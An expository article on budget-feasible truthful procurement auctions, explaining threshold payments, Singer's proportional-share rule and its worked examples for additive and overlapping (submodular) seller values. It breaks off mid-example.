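# Budget-Feasible Truthful Procurement Auctions: How Threshold Payments Keep Total Spending Within a Hard Budget

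## Buying from sellers with private costs under a hard budget

In a budget-feasible procurement auction, one buyer with a fixed sum of money buys from several sellers whose costs only they know. A procurement auction is also called a reverse auction because the sellers compete instead of the buyers. The sellers name prices and the buyer chooses among them. Singer (2010) opened the study of such auctions under a strict spending limit in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, asking how much a buyer can obtain if total payments may never exceed the budget. A "mechanism" is the full set of rules of an auction. The question arises wherever someone with a grant or allocation hires many small suppliers. A 2024 survey by Liu, Chan and colleagues, also titled *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, lists crowdsourcing, bike sharing, the purchase of sensor readings from phone users, and federated learning, in which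 the owner of a machine-learning task pays many parties to help train a model.

Sellers gain by overstating their costs. An auction can remove this incentive only by paying winners more than they asked for, and the extra can be many times the buyer's budget.

### The model

There are n sellers. Seller i offers one indivisible item, which costs her c_i ≥ 0 to supply. Only she knows c_i. She submits a bid b_i, which may differ from c_i. The buyer has a budget B and a value function v, where v(S) is the value of buying from exactly the sellers in S. Everyone knows B and v. Buying nothing has value 0, and buying an additional item never lowers the value.

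Once the bids are in, the auction picks the winners and a payment p_i for each of them. Losers receive nothing. A winner's profit is p_i − c_i, a loser's is zero, and each seller bids so as to make her own profit as large as possible. The auction has to satisfy these conditions:

- It is truthful: bidding the true cost is each seller's best choice, whatever the others bid.
- It is individually rational: no winner receives less than her bid.
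- It is budget-feasible: the payments add up to at most B, for every set of bids.

Subject to these constraints, the buyer wants the highest value v(S). Leftover money counts for nothing, which suits a research grant or a department's yearly allocation but is a poor fit for a firm that keeps its savings. Eden, Goldner and colleagues (2026), in *From Welfare to Utility*, study the firm's goal, value minus payments, and find that without some knowledge of how costs are distributed, no auction guarantees any positive fraction of it, even with a single seller. Suppose the item is worth 1 to the buyer. If the buyer offers less than 1, the seller's cost may lie between the offer and 1, and a profitable purchase is lost. An offer of 1 leaves no profit. Drawing the price at random does not help, because a cost very close to 1 exceeds almost every draw below 1. When the goal is instead to maximize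 value under a budget, guarantees can hold for every possible set of costs.

The auction can discard every bid above B at the start, because it could never pay such a seller enough. Amanatidis, Kleer and Schäfer (2022) check in *Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design for Non-monotone Submodular Objectives* that this gives no seller a reason to lie. A seller whose cost exceeds B could get in with a lower bid, but she would then receive at most B and lose money. From here on, we can therefore assume that every cost is at most B.

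### Why honest bids require threshold payments

Suppose a buyer with a budget of 100 will accept any bid up to 100, and the only seller has a cost of 30. If the buyer pays the bid, the seller earns nothing by bidding 30 and earns 70 by bidding 100. She will therefore bid 100, and the buyer does not learn her cost.

Suppose instead that the buyer pays 100 for any bid up to 100. The bid then decides only whether the seller sells. Her profit is 70 whether she bids 30, 60 or 100, so she gains nothing by exaggerating her cost. The buyer pays no less than before, because the seller has no competitor. If a second seller offers an identical item at a cost of 45, and the buyer needs only one item and takes the lower bid, the winner's payment falls to 45, the highest bid at which she would still have won.

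That figure is the threshold payment, and a theorem of the economist Roger Myerson makes it compulsory. Call a selection rule monotone if a winner who lowers her bid, while the other bids stay put, still wins. For sellers with a single private number each, and with losers receiving nothing, Myerson's characterization runs: an auction is truthful and individually rational if and only if its selection rule is monotone and it pays every winner her threshold payment. (Some papers write the threshold as the lowest losing bid and others as the highest winning one. Under a monotone rule the two limits coincide.)

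Threshold payments make honest bidding a seller's best choice. With the other bids fixed, let t be her threshold. She wins with any bid below t, loses with any bid above it, and receives t whenever she wins. If her cost c_i is below t, bidding honestly earns her t − c_i, and no other bid earns more. If her cost is above t, she can win only by bidding less than her cost, and she then loses money because she is paid only t.

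For the converse, suppose a seller would win with a bid of 50 and lose with a bid of 30. If her cost is 30, she does better to bid 50, since an individually rational auction then pays her at least 50. So a truthful auction's rule must be monotone. Her payment also can't vary among her winning bids, or she would choose the best-paid one. This fixed payment p must equal the threshold t. If p were below t, a bid between the two would win but pay her less than she bid, which violates individual rationality. If p were above t, a seller with a cost between the two would profit by bidding below t.

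Singer notes in a footnote that the selection rule determines the payments, so whether an auction stays within budget depends only on that rule. A designer therefore cannot pick good winners first and then look for affordable payments.

### The budget limits payments, not costs

The standard truthful auction in economics is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which selects the best outcome according to the bids and pays each winner her threshold payment. These payments can exceed the buyer's budget B. In Singer's example, all n items have the same value, one costs B, and the rest cost very little. VCG buys the n − 1 cheap items and pays B for each, so it spends (n − 1)B.

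Suppose the budget B is 100, ten sellers have costs of 1, and an eleventh has a cost of 100. The best affordable purchase is the ten cheap items, which cost their sellers 10 in total. Each of these sellers could have bid up to 91 and still won, because the other nine need only 9. The auction must therefore pay each of them 91, or 910 altogether. As the small costs approach zero, each payment approaches 100, which is Singer's figure.

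Cutting every payment to 10 would keep spending within the budget, but a seller with a cost of 15 would still win under this selection rule and be paid less than her cost. The selection rule itself has to change. If the buyer rejects any of the ten who bids above 10, each threshold drops to 10 and the total is exactly 100, which is the idea behind Singer's proportional-share rule. The drawback is that the buyer now turns away a seller with a cost of 15 whom the budget could easily have covered.

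Sometimes the refusal leaves the buyer with nothing. Chen, Gravin and Lu (2010) give the smallest case in *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms*. A buyer with budget B = 1 wants a route from s to t that runs over two links in sequence, owned by different sellers who each have cost 0. Suppose the auction always buys the route when the costs fit the budget. If one seller bids 0, the other can bid up to 1 and the route still fits the budget, so each seller's threshold is 1. The buyer therefore owes 2, which is twice the budget.

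### How to measure what the auction obtains

A truthful auction that never overspends must therefore sometimes buy less than the buyer could have afforded with known costs. The approximation ratio measures how much less in the worst case. Let opt be the highest v(S) among sets whose true costs add up to at most B. An auction has approximation ratio α if it obtains a value of at least opt/α for every possible set of costs, so a ratio of 1 would be perfect and a ratio of 3 guarantees a third of opt. (Chen and colleagues invert the fraction in their definition, but their results follow the usual convention.) The benchmark is demanding because opt is what a buyer could obtain by knowing every cost and paying each seller exactly that. No truthful budget-feasible auction can match it in general, even for the simplest value functions.

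When values add up, many proofs use a second benchmark, the fractional optimum, which is the best value the buyer could get within the budget if it knew the costs and could buy parts of items. With B = 10 and two items that each cost 6 and are worth 6, opt is 6, since only one item fits. The fractional optimum is 10, from one whole item and two thirds of the other. Gravin, Jin and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* that the fractional optimum is more convenient because it can be computed quickly, by buying items in decreasing order of value per unit of cost until the money runs out. Finding opt is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no fast method for it is known.

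The fractional optimum is at least opt and at most twice opt. It consists of some whole items that fit the budget together, plus part of one further item that fits the budget alone, so the whole items and the partial item are each worth at most opt. Without the assumption c_i ≤ B, the further item might not fit the budget, and the fractional optimum could be arbitrarily many times opt. Because the fractional optimum is at least opt, any guarantee against it also holds against opt.

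When an auction is randomized, its ratio compares opt with the expected value, but truthfulness and the budget still hold for every outcome of the coin flips. A universally truthful auction is a lottery over deterministic truthful auctions, so honest bidding is best even for a seller who sees the coins before she bids. *Worst-Case Mechanism Design via Bayesian Analysis* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with the weaker Bayesian notion, under which honest bidding is best only on average over a known distribution of the other sellers' costs. The auction in *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2025) is truthful and stays within the budget with probability 1, and only its value guarantee is an average. A buyer who runs a randomized auction once may get less than the average value.

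### Items that are worth little without each other

The two-link route already suggests that some buyers can't be guaranteed a good outcome. Singer's clearest example is a corkscrew and many bottles of wine. A set of items is worth the number of items in it if it includes the corkscrew, and nothing otherwise. Let B = 100 and let the corkscrew and each of twenty bottles cost 1. If the buyer knows these costs, it can buy all 21 items for 21.

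A deterministic auction with any finite approximation ratio must buy the corkscrew at every bid up to 100, because otherwise the buyer would get a value of 0 when 1 was possible. The corkscrew seller's threshold is therefore 100, so the auction pays her the entire budget. No money remains for bottles, and the buyer gets a value of 1 instead of 21. The gap grows without limit as the bottles become cheaper and more numerous.

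Items like these, which are worth more together than separately, are complements. Singer proves a broader result for the problem of hiring a team, where the buyer needs a group of sellers who can complete a job together, such as the sellers of every link in a route. An incomplete team is worth nothing. If every possible team has more than one member, no deterministic, truthful, budget-feasible auction has a finite approximation ratio.

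To prove this, consider a team of three and a budget of B = 90, where each member bids 10 and every outsider bids 90. Any other team includes an outsider and at least one more person, so it costs more than 90, and the auction must hire these three. If one member raises her bid to 70, the team costs exactly 90 and is still the only affordable one, so the auction must still hire it. Each member's threshold is therefore at least 70, and the payments total at least 210. In general, if each of the k members bids ε < B/k, each threshold is at least B − (k − 1)ε, so the k thresholds add up to more than B.

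Singer's proof covers only deterministic auctions, but randomizing does not help the buyer either. In the two-link example with B = 1, many pairs of costs add up to exactly 1, such as (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4). If a deterministic auction bought the route at both of these pairs, by monotonicity it would also buy at (0.2, 0.4). There the first link could have bid 0.6 and the second 0.8 and still won, so the payments would total at least 1.4. The same argument applies to any two such pairs, so a deterministic auction can buy at no more than one of them. A randomized auction is a lottery over deterministic ones, so among any thousand pairs there is one at which it buys with probability at most 1/1000. Using more pairs makes this bound as small as we like.

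Frugality research studies a buyer who has no fixed budget but must hire a complete team, and who tries to pay as little as possible for it. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (Chen, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) begins with a choice between one link of cost 1 and a chain of n links of cost 0 each. VCG buys the chain and pays 1 for every link, or n in total. The aim is to find mechanisms that overpay less. In the budgeted problem, the buyer instead has a spending cap and maximizes the value of what it buys.

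### Values without complements

Bei and colleagues conclude that values without complements are the widest class for which one can hope to find good budget-feasible auctions. Researchers distinguish four main kinds within this class, each containing the one before.

| Class | Condition on v | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | v(S) is the sum of a fixed value v_i for each seller in S | a is worth 3, b is worth 4, both together 7 |
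| Submodular | a seller's marginal contribution, v(S with i) − v(S), never grows as S grows | advertisement a reaches three people and b reaches two, one of whom also sees a: 3, 2, and 4 together |
| XOS | v(S) is the largest of several additive values f_1(S), …, f_m(S) | a workshop makes either chairs, where a and b are worth 2 each, or a table, where only c counts and is worth 3 |
| Subadditive | v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for all sets S and T | of three identical items, any one or two are worth 1 and all three are worth 2 |

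The corkscrew fails the last condition, since the corkscrew alone is worth 1, a bottle alone 0, and the pair 2.

Submodular values have diminishing returns, usually because items overlap. In the advertisement example, advertisement b adds 2 by itself but only 1 when a is already included.

The workshop breaks that pattern. If the buyer already has c, adding b contributes nothing, because the table is worth 3 and a single chair part is worth only 2. If the buyer has both a and c, adding b contributes 1, because the two chair parts together are worth 4. The marginal contribution of b grows with the set, so the value is not submodular, though it is XOS. It still has no complements, in the sense that no set is worth more than the sum of its pieces' separate values.

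The three identical items separate the last two classes, because their value is subadditive but not XOS. If it were XOS, one of the additive functions would give all three items 2 in total and no pair more than 1. Each item belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' values under that function would add up to 4, but three pairs worth at most 1 each add up to at most 3. *Budget Feasible Mechanism Design* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2012) gives the general form of this test. If sets are given fractional weights so that, for every item of S, the weights of the sets containing it add up to at least 1, then the sets' weighted values must add up to at least v(S). This is why XOS is also called fractionally subadditive. Here, giving each pair weight one half covers every item, but the weighted values add up to only 1.5, less than the 2 required.

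Liu and colleagues point out that, because the classes are nested, an auction built for a wider class also works for a narrower one. But the known guarantees get worse as the class widens, so it helps to identify the narrowest class that the buyer's values belong to before choosing an auction.

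## Choosing winners and payments when values add up

When values are additive, an item is worth the same to the buyer whoever else is selling, so the buyer is uncertain only about the sellers' costs. Singer's proportional-share rule picks winners whose threshold payments never add up to more than B. The buyer who refused any of ten identical sellers asking for more than 10 was already following this rule, but that buyer knew it wanted ten sellers. In general, the number of sellers a buyer can pay depends on their bids, so the rule has to determine the number of winners and their payments together.

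Eden and colleagues trace the additive version to an early preprint by Singer and Christos Papadimitriou. Chen and colleagues restate it as Greedy-KS, after the knapsack problem. Honest bidding will turn out to be best, so below c_i stands for both seller i's cost and her bid, except where a seller is lying.

### Equal values

Suppose every item is worth the same, so the buyer wants as many as possible. List the sellers from the lowest bid to the highest, c_1 ≤ c_2 ≤ … ≤ c_n. The buyer finds the largest k for which c_k ≤ B/k and buys from sellers 1 to k. B/k is what each winner would get if k of them split the budget B equally. Seller k has the highest bid among the winners, so an equal split that covers her bid also covers the others'.

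The buyer can find k by going down the list and stopping at the first seller whose bid exceeds her split. Bids rise along the list while the split shrinks, so no later seller could pass. With B = 100 and bids of 10, 20, 24, 30 and 40, the splits are 100, 50, 33.33, 25 and 20. The first three sellers pass, but the fourth bids 30 and her split is 25, so k = 3.

Each winner receives min{B/k, c_{k+1}}, or B/k if every seller won. Here B/k is 33.33 and c_{k+1} is 30, so the three winners receive 30 each and the buyer spends 90.

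Paying each winner B/k would be simpler and would use up the budget exactly, but Singer shows with a three-seller example that it can reward lying. Suppose B = 10 and the sellers' costs are 3, 4.5 and 4.8. (Singer sets the third cost at exactly 5, which leaves that seller nothing to gain, so the figures here differ slightly.) If everyone is honest, the first two sellers win and receive 5 each. But the third seller could bid 4.4, take the second seller's place, collect 5 and earn 0.2. Under the correct formula, the same lie would bring her min{5, 4.5} = 4.5, which is less than her cost.

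With equal values, the rule buys at least half as many items as the buyer could have afforded with known costs. Let ℓ be the number of items the buyer could afford, taking the cheapest first, and let m be ℓ/2 rounded up. There are at least m sellers from m to ℓ. Each costs at least c_m, and together they cost at most B, so c_m ≤ B/m and the rule buys from at least m sellers. In the example above, the four cheapest sellers cost 84 in total, so ℓ = 4, and the rule buys three. Singer's version of the proof also covers a buyer whose value depends only on the number of items, provided each further item adds no more value than the one before.

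### Unequal values

When items differ in value, the buyer compares sellers by what they offer for the money, and it divides the budget in proportion to value instead of equally. Discard all bids above B, then:

1. List the sellers by value per cost, v_i/c_i, from highest to lowest. This is the same as listing them by cost per unit of value, c_i/v_i, from lowest to highest, which avoids dividing by a cost of zero. Break ties by an order fixed before the bids come in.
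2. Go down the list. Admit seller k if c_k ≤ B·v_k/(v_1 + … + v_k). The sum is the value admitted so far, including hers.
3. Stop at the first seller who fails this test. The sellers already admitted are the winning set S.
4. Pay each winner i the smaller of B·v_i/v(S) and v_i·c_{k+1}/v_{k+1}, where k+1 is the seller who failed. If nobody failed, pay the first amount.

The right-hand side of the test in step 2 is seller k's proportional share of the budget. Dividing both sides by v_k gives c_k/v_k ≤ B/(v_1 + … + v_k). As with equal values, the left side never decreases along the list and the right side never increases.

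The last winner passed the test when the total value was already v(S), so her bid per unit of value is at most B/v(S). The other winners' bids per unit of value are no higher. Every winner's bid is therefore at most B·v_i/v(S), her proportional share of the budget in the final set, as well as her share in the smaller set that existed when the buyer admitted her. The proofs below rely heavily on this bound.

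Here is the rule with B = 100 and four sellers, already in the right order.

| Seller | Value | Cost | Cost per unit of value | Value so far, including hers | Her share of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 40 | 100 | wins |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 70 | 42.86 | wins |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 90 | 22.22 | wins |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 1.10 | 100 | 10 | loses |

Seller 4 asks for 11 but her share would be only 10, so the buyer stops with a value of 90. The first term of the payment formula gives the winners 44.44, 33.33 and 22.22. The second term, each winner's value times seller 4's cost per unit of value (1.1), gives 44, 33 and 22. The buyer pays the second set of amounts because each is smaller, for a total of 99.

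The four costs add up to only 69, so a buyer who knew them would have bought everything. But an auction that bought all four items whenever the bids fit the budget would buy from seller 1 at any bid up to 49, from sellers 2 and 3 at any bid up to 51 each, and from seller 4 at any bid up to 42. Its threshold payments would therefore total at least 193.

The rule can pass over a single seller whose value to the buyer exceeds the winners' combined value, so a usable auction adds a safeguard for this case.

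### One price per unit of value

Every winner receives the same payment per unit of value, in this case 1.1. Anari, Goel and Nikzad (2014), in *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing*, use this to describe the rule as a falling price. The buyer first announces a price r per unit of value that is high enough for every seller to accept. If buying from all the willing sellers at that price would cost more than B, the buyer lowers r slightly, sellers whose cost per unit of value exceeds r drop out, and the buyer checks again. The buyer stops once the budget covers all the remaining sellers.

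In the four-seller example, all four sellers are still willing at r = 1.1, and buying their total value of 100 would cost 110. Just below 1.1, seller 4 leaves. The remaining value of 90 costs 99 at that price, which is within the budget, so the price stops falling.

If seller 4's cost were 15, she would drop out at a price of 1.5, but the other three would still cost 135 in total. The price would have to fall further, to 100/90 = 1.11, and the winners would receive the full 44.44, 33.33 and 22.22. So the second term of the formula applies when a seller's departure is enough to bring the total cost within the budget, and the first applies when the price has to fall further after she leaves.

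Anari and colleagues show that in large markets, where each seller's cost is tiny compared with the budget, this auction obtains at least half the value the buyer could have bought if the costs were known. Gravin and colleagues also begin by dropping the sellers with the lowest value per cost. They remark that continuing until the remaining sellers fit the budget would essentially give the older rule, but they stop earlier and offer posted prices to the sellers who remain. Eden and colleagues use a similar selection test to maximize the buyer's value minus the sellers' costs, instead of value alone, and guarantee about 29 percent of the best possible result.

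### Why the formula gives the threshold payments

Suppose sellers 1 to k win, and let V = v(S) and r = min(B/V, c_{k+1}/v_{k+1}). Under the formula, winner i receives v_i·r. This is her threshold payment if she would win with any lower bid and lose with any higher one while the other bids stay fixed.

Suppose seller i bids less than v_i·r. Her bid per unit of value is then below that of seller k+1, so everyone ahead of her on the list belongs to S. The buyer admits each of them, because each asks for at most B/V per unit and the total value admitted never exceeds V. Adding seller i keeps the total at most V, and she asks for less than B/V per unit, so she wins.

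Now suppose she bids more than v_i·r. There are two cases, depending on which limit she has passed.

- She asks for more than B/V per unit. The other winners ask for at most B/V, so they all stand ahead of her, and the total including her is at least V. Her share of the budget is then at most B·v_i/V, which is less than her bid.
- She asks for more per unit than seller k+1. Now seller k+1 and all the other winners stand ahead of her, and the total including her is at least V + v_{k+1}. The buyer originally refused seller k+1 because c_{k+1}/v_{k+1} was greater than B/(V + v_{k+1}). Seller i asks for even more per unit, so she fails too.

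(The buyer may stop before it reaches her, but then she loses anyway.)

If every seller wins, there is no seller k+1, so only the first case can arise. The threshold is therefore exactly v_i·r, and the auction is truthful by Myerson's theorem.

Total spending stays within the budget because no payment exceeds its first term, and the first terms add up to B·(v_1 + … + v_k)/V = B.

No winner receives less than her bid, because her cost per unit is at most B/V and at most that of seller k+1. (At one point the preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

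### What happens without the second term

Paying only the first term would also respect the budget and give every winner at least her bid, but the auction would not be truthful. This problem is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up in the buyer's accounts.

In the four-seller example, seller 1 would then receive 44.44 instead of 44. Suppose her true cost is 44.2. If she bids honestly, her cost per unit is 1.105, just above seller 4's 1.1, so she drops to the end of the list. The buyer admits sellers 2 and 3 and then seller 4, whose share is now 100·10/60 = 16.67. Seller 1's share is then 100·40/100 = 40, which is below her cost, so she loses. If she bids 18 instead, she wins and receives 44.44, a profit of 0.24. At the correct payment of 44, she would lose 0.2 by bidding 18.

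The gap between the two terms can be large. If seller 4's cost were 10.1, the correct payment to seller 1 would be 40.4, and paying her the first term would be about 4 too much. If her cost fell between those two payments, she would have a reason to lie about it.

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that does pay the first term alone, but asks for no bids. Each contributor decides whether to join, and for additive values she receives B·v_i/v(S), where S is the set of everyone who joined. With seller 1's cost at 44.2, nobody would gain by changing her decision in more than one outcome. In one, sellers 1, 2 and 3 join. Seller 1 receives 44.44 and stays, and seller 4 would get only 10 by joining, less than her cost of 11. In another, sellers 2, 3 and 4 join, and seller 1 stays out because she would get only 40. The platform's value is 90 in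 the first case and 60 in the second.

The second term of the auction's formula compares what the two sellers ask per unit of value, and seller 4 wins on that comparison.

Such stable outcomes are called pure Nash equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that one always exists under this payment rule if every cost is below B. If no cost exceeds a fraction λ of the budget, the best affordable value is at most (2 − λ)/(1 − λ) times the value at any equilibrium. This bound approaches 2 as costs become small relative to the budget, and no deterministic payment rule that does not depend on costs can guarantee better than 2. Anari and colleagues give the same guarantee, half the best affordable value, for the auction in large markets. For this rule, collecting bids therefore does not improve the large-market guarantee, but it spares sellers from guessing what the others will do and makes the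 outcome predictable.

### A winner cannot change who else wins

Under the proportional-share rule with additive values, a winning seller can't change who else wins by changing her bid, as long as she still wins and the other bids stay fixed. This is true even though her bid determines her place on the list. Neogi and colleagues call this property "no-bossiness."

Chen and colleagues prove it by looking at the first seller on whom the two runs disagree. Let i be the winner in question, and let S and S′ be the winning sets under her two bids. The other sellers are in the same order in both runs, and the buyer admits sellers from the top of the list without skipping any. Apart from i, each winning set therefore consists of the other sellers up to some point in that order, so if the sets differ, one contains the other. Suppose S is the larger, and let j be the first seller in S but not in S′.

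In the run that produced S′, the buyer admitted all of S′ and then stopped at j, so c_j/v_j > B/(v(S′) + v_j). But j won in the other run, so c_j/v_j ≤ B/v(S). Since S contains j and all of S′, v(S) ≥ v(S′) + v_j, and therefore c_j/v_j ≤ B/(v(S′) + v_j). This contradicts the first inequality, so the sets cannot differ.

A second proof that the auction stays within budget does not need the payment formula. If a winner raises her bid to just below her threshold, she still wins, and the winning set is still S. Every winner bids at most her proportional share of the budget, B·v_i/v(S), so her threshold is also at most that share. The winners' shares add up to B, so the total payment is at most B.

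The argument works for any monotone rule under which winners never bid more than their share in the final set and no winner can change that set while still winning. A designer who alters the rule can check both conditions directly. The second condition fails once sellers' contributions overlap, because a seller who moves along the list changes how much the others add. Different winners' thresholds may then refer to different winning sets, and the shares need not add up to B.

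A winner's bid doesn't affect the other winners' payments either, since these depend only on S and on the bid of the first seller refused. That seller can raise the winners' payments by bidding higher. If seller 4 bids 15 instead of 11, she still loses, but the three winners receive 100 in total instead of 99. Truthfulness doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that no seller gains by lying on her own.

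### A limit on rules that treat sellers alike

Splitting the budget in proportion to value may look like one reasonable choice among many. For equal values, Singer shows how little room there is for anything else. The result concerns deterministic rules that meet two conditions:

- Anonymity: if seller i wins, and i and j then exchange bids while the rest stay the same, j wins.
- Weak stability: when a winner lowers her bid, every other winner still wins.

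Any budget-feasible rule with both properties must keep every winner's cost at or below B/|S|, where |S| is the number of winners.

Suppose B = 100 and such a rule accepts three sellers who bid 10, 20 and 40, the last of which is above 100/3. If the second seller lowers her bid to 10, she still wins by monotonicity, and the other two still win by weak stability. If the third seller then lowers her bid from 40 to 10, all three still win, and each now bids 10.

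The third seller won with a bid of 40 while the others bid 10, so her threshold is at least 40. By anonymity, either of the others would also have won with a bid of 40 against two bids of 10. When all three bid 10, each threshold is therefore at least 40, and the buyer owes at least 120.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose a winner i bids more than B/|S|. The other winners lower their bids, one at a time, to the lowest bid in S, and then i does the same. Her threshold is at least her original bid, and by anonymity so is every other winner's. The |S| payments therefore add up to more than B.

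No rule of this kind therefore buys from more sellers than the proportional-share rule does. If such a rule buys from m sellers, at least m sellers have costs of at most B/m. Then c_m ≤ B/m, so the proportional-share rule also buys from at least m sellers. When all items are worth the same, a designer who wants to buy more items than the proportional-share rule does has to give up one of the two conditions or use randomness.

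Anonymity excludes any rule that favors particular sellers. Suppose the buyer has a budget of 100 and offers one seller a posted price of 70 and an identical seller 30. This rule is truthful and never exceeds the budget. If the sellers' costs are 60 and 10, both accept, although 60 is more than half of the budget. But if they exchanged costs, the seller offered 30 would refuse, so the rule is not anonymous.

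Taken literally, the definition also excludes the proportional-share rule. If two sellers of equal value both bid 60, the rule picks only one of them. Exchanging two equal bids changes nothing, so anonymity would require the other seller to win as well. The condition therefore has to be read as applying only to bids without ties. The proof still works if the bids it makes equal differ very slightly instead.

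Weak stability excludes rules under which a winner can make another winner lose by lowering her own bid. The theorem fails without this condition, as an artificial example shows. Suppose B = 100 and there are three sellers, each with a threshold that depends on the other two bids. The threshold is 40 if the others bid 10 and 30, 30 if they bid 10 and 40 or 30 and 40, and 0 otherwise. This rule is anonymous and never pays out more than 100. With bids of 10, 30 and 40, all three sellers win and receive 30, 30 and 40, even though the last bid is above 33.33. But if the seller who bid 40 lowers her bid to 10, the seller who bid 30 no longer wins.

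The bound of B/|S| does not apply when values are unequal, because the buyer then has good reason to treat sellers differently. In the four-seller example, seller 1 could bid 43 and still win alongside sellers 2 and 3, although an equal split of the budget would give each of them 33.33. Total payments still stay within the budget because sellers 2 and 3 are worth less and have lower thresholds.

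## Choosing winners and payments when sellers' contributions overlap

When values are submodular, sellers' contributions overlap, and a seller's value depends on who else the buyer has hired. Singer extended the proportional-share rule to such values by measuring each seller by how much she adds to those already chosen. A seller's bid then affects how much she adds, how much the others add and sometimes who else wins, so the payment formula and the budget proof for additive values both fail.

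### Selecting by contribution per cost

Let B′ be the amount of money that the buyer divides into shares. With additive values, B′ was the whole budget B, but with overlapping contributions it has to be smaller. The buyer discards all bids above B, starts with an empty set S and proceeds as follows:

1. For each seller outside S, divide her marginal contribution to S by her bid, and pick the seller with the highest ratio.
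2. Admit her if her bid is at most B′ times her marginal contribution, divided by the value of S with her included.
3. If she passes, return to step 1, because the other sellers' contributions may have shrunk. If she fails, stop.

Let m_i be the value seller i added when the buyer admitted her. If the winners are numbered 1 to k in order of admission, then m_1 + … + m_k = v(S). The ratio m_i/c_i never rises from one winner to the next, because each winner offered the best ratio at her turn and a seller's contribution never grows as the set does. The last winner passed the test c_k ≤ B′·m_k/v(S), so every winner satisfies c_i ≤ B′·m_i/v(S), just as with additive values. Summing these bounds shows that the winners' bids total at most B′.

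The rule is monotone, meaning that a winner who lowers her bid still wins. The buyer makes the same choices until it picks her, which now happens no later than before. She therefore adds at least as much value, and the total value including her is no larger, so her share of the total is at least as large. Since her bid is also smaller, she still passes the test. By Myerson's theorem, the auction is truthful with threshold payments.

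### A winner can change who else wins

Suppose seller a's advertisement reaches 4 people and seller b's reaches 3. Together they reach 5, because 2 people would see both. The budget B is 24, and the buyer divides B′ = 12. Seller a bids 1 and b bids 3.

Seller a offers 4 people per unit of money and b offers 1, so the buyer considers a first. Seller a's share is 12 and she wins. Once a is chosen, b would add only 1 person, so b's share is 12·1/5 = 2.4. This is less than her bid of 3, so a wins alone.

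If a bids 4.5 instead, she offers only 0.89 people per unit of money and b goes first. Seller b's share is 12, so she wins. Seller a then adds 2 people, and her share of 12·2/5 = 4.8 covers her bid, so she wins too.

Seller a's threshold is 4.8. She wins in first place if she bids below 4, wins in second place if she bids between 4 and 4.8, and loses if she bids more. She receives 4.8 whether she bids 1 or 4.5, but her bid affects whether b sells anything. The buyer reaches 4 people if she bids 1 and 5 if she bids 4.5, so a lower bid can leave the buyer with less.

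The payment formula for additive values is not truthful when sellers' contributions overlap. With m_a in place of a fixed value, it would set seller a's payment at 12 if she bid 1, since both of its terms equal 12, and at 4.8 if she bid 4.5. If her true cost were 6, she would lose the auction by bidding honestly, but she could bid 1, collect 12 and make a profit of 6.

Threshold payments remove that incentive, but the two sellers can still gain by acting together. When a bids 4.5, b wins with any bid up to 3.375, above which a would overtake her. Seller b is therefore paid 3.375, for a profit of 0.375. If a's true cost is 1, she loses nothing by bidding 4.5, so b could share that profit with her in return for the higher bid.

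A seller's Shapley value does not depend on any particular order, because it averages the seller's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the sellers could join. However, Singer reports that a selection rule based on Shapley values cannot guarantee a ratio better than √n. Anagnostides and colleagues study a platform that collects no bids and pays everyone who joins. If that platform divides its budget in proportion to Shapley values, there may be no stable outcome, even when every cost is tiny.

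The platform can instead pay each member B/v(S) times the value that the set would lose without her. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, with this payment, their results for additive values, on stable outcomes and the value these guarantee, also hold for submodular values. In the example, a and b would receive 24·2/5 = 9.6 and 24·1/5 = 4.8, so both would join. The platform would spend only 14.4 because neither seller is paid for the 2 people they both reach.

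### Singer's formula for the threshold

To find the threshold of seller i, Singer runs the rule without her. Number the other sellers in the order in which the buyer considers them, and let k′ be the last one it admits. Seller i could win at any position from 1 to k′ + 1. At position j, the buyer has already admitted the first j − 1 of the others, and i's bid faces two limits:

- The order limit: she has to offer at least as much value per cost as seller j. If i would add x at this point and j would add y, the limit is x·c_j/y.
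- The budget limit: her bid must not exceed her share, which is B′·x divided by the value of the set with i in it.

To find the threshold, we take the smaller limit at each position, then the largest of these numbers. For seller a in the example, b is the only other seller and passes her test, so k′ = 1 and there are two positions to check.

| Position of a | People a adds | Order limit | Budget limit | Smaller of the two |
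|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, ahead of b | 4 | 4·3/3 = 4 | 12·4/4 = 12 | 4 |
| Second, after b | 2 | none, as no seller is left | 12·2/5 = 4.8 | 4.8 |

The larger entry in the last column is 4.8, which agrees with the direct calculation.

To see why the formula works, let θ be its result and r the position that produces it. If i bids less than θ, her bid is below the order limit at r, so the buyer picks her at position r or earlier. Budget limits never rise from one position to the next, because at later positions she adds less and the total value is higher. The budget limit at the position where the buyer picks her is therefore at least θ, which is more than her bid, so she wins.

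If a seller bids more than θ, her bid exceeds the order limit, the budget limit, or both at every position. The buyer reaches her only at a position where she meets the order limit, so her bid must exceed the budget limit there, and she loses. She also loses if the buyer stops at seller k′ + 1 before reaching her.

The order limits can rise or fall from one position to the next. At later positions seller i adds less value, but the seller she has to beat charges more per unit of value. Computing her payment therefore requires checking every position, not just the one where she won.

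### Dividing the whole budget can overspend

This example shows what happens if the buyer divides all of B when contributions overlap. Let B′ = B = 24. Seller p reaches 12 people and q reaches 12 others. Seller r reaches 5 of these people, 1 of p's and 4 of q's. Seller p bids 1, q bids 12 and r bids 4.5.

The buyer selects p first. Seller q then adds 1 person per unit of money and r adds 4/4.5 = 0.89, so the buyer considers q next. Her share is 24·12/24 = 12, which equals her bid, so she wins. Seller r would then add no one new, so r loses.

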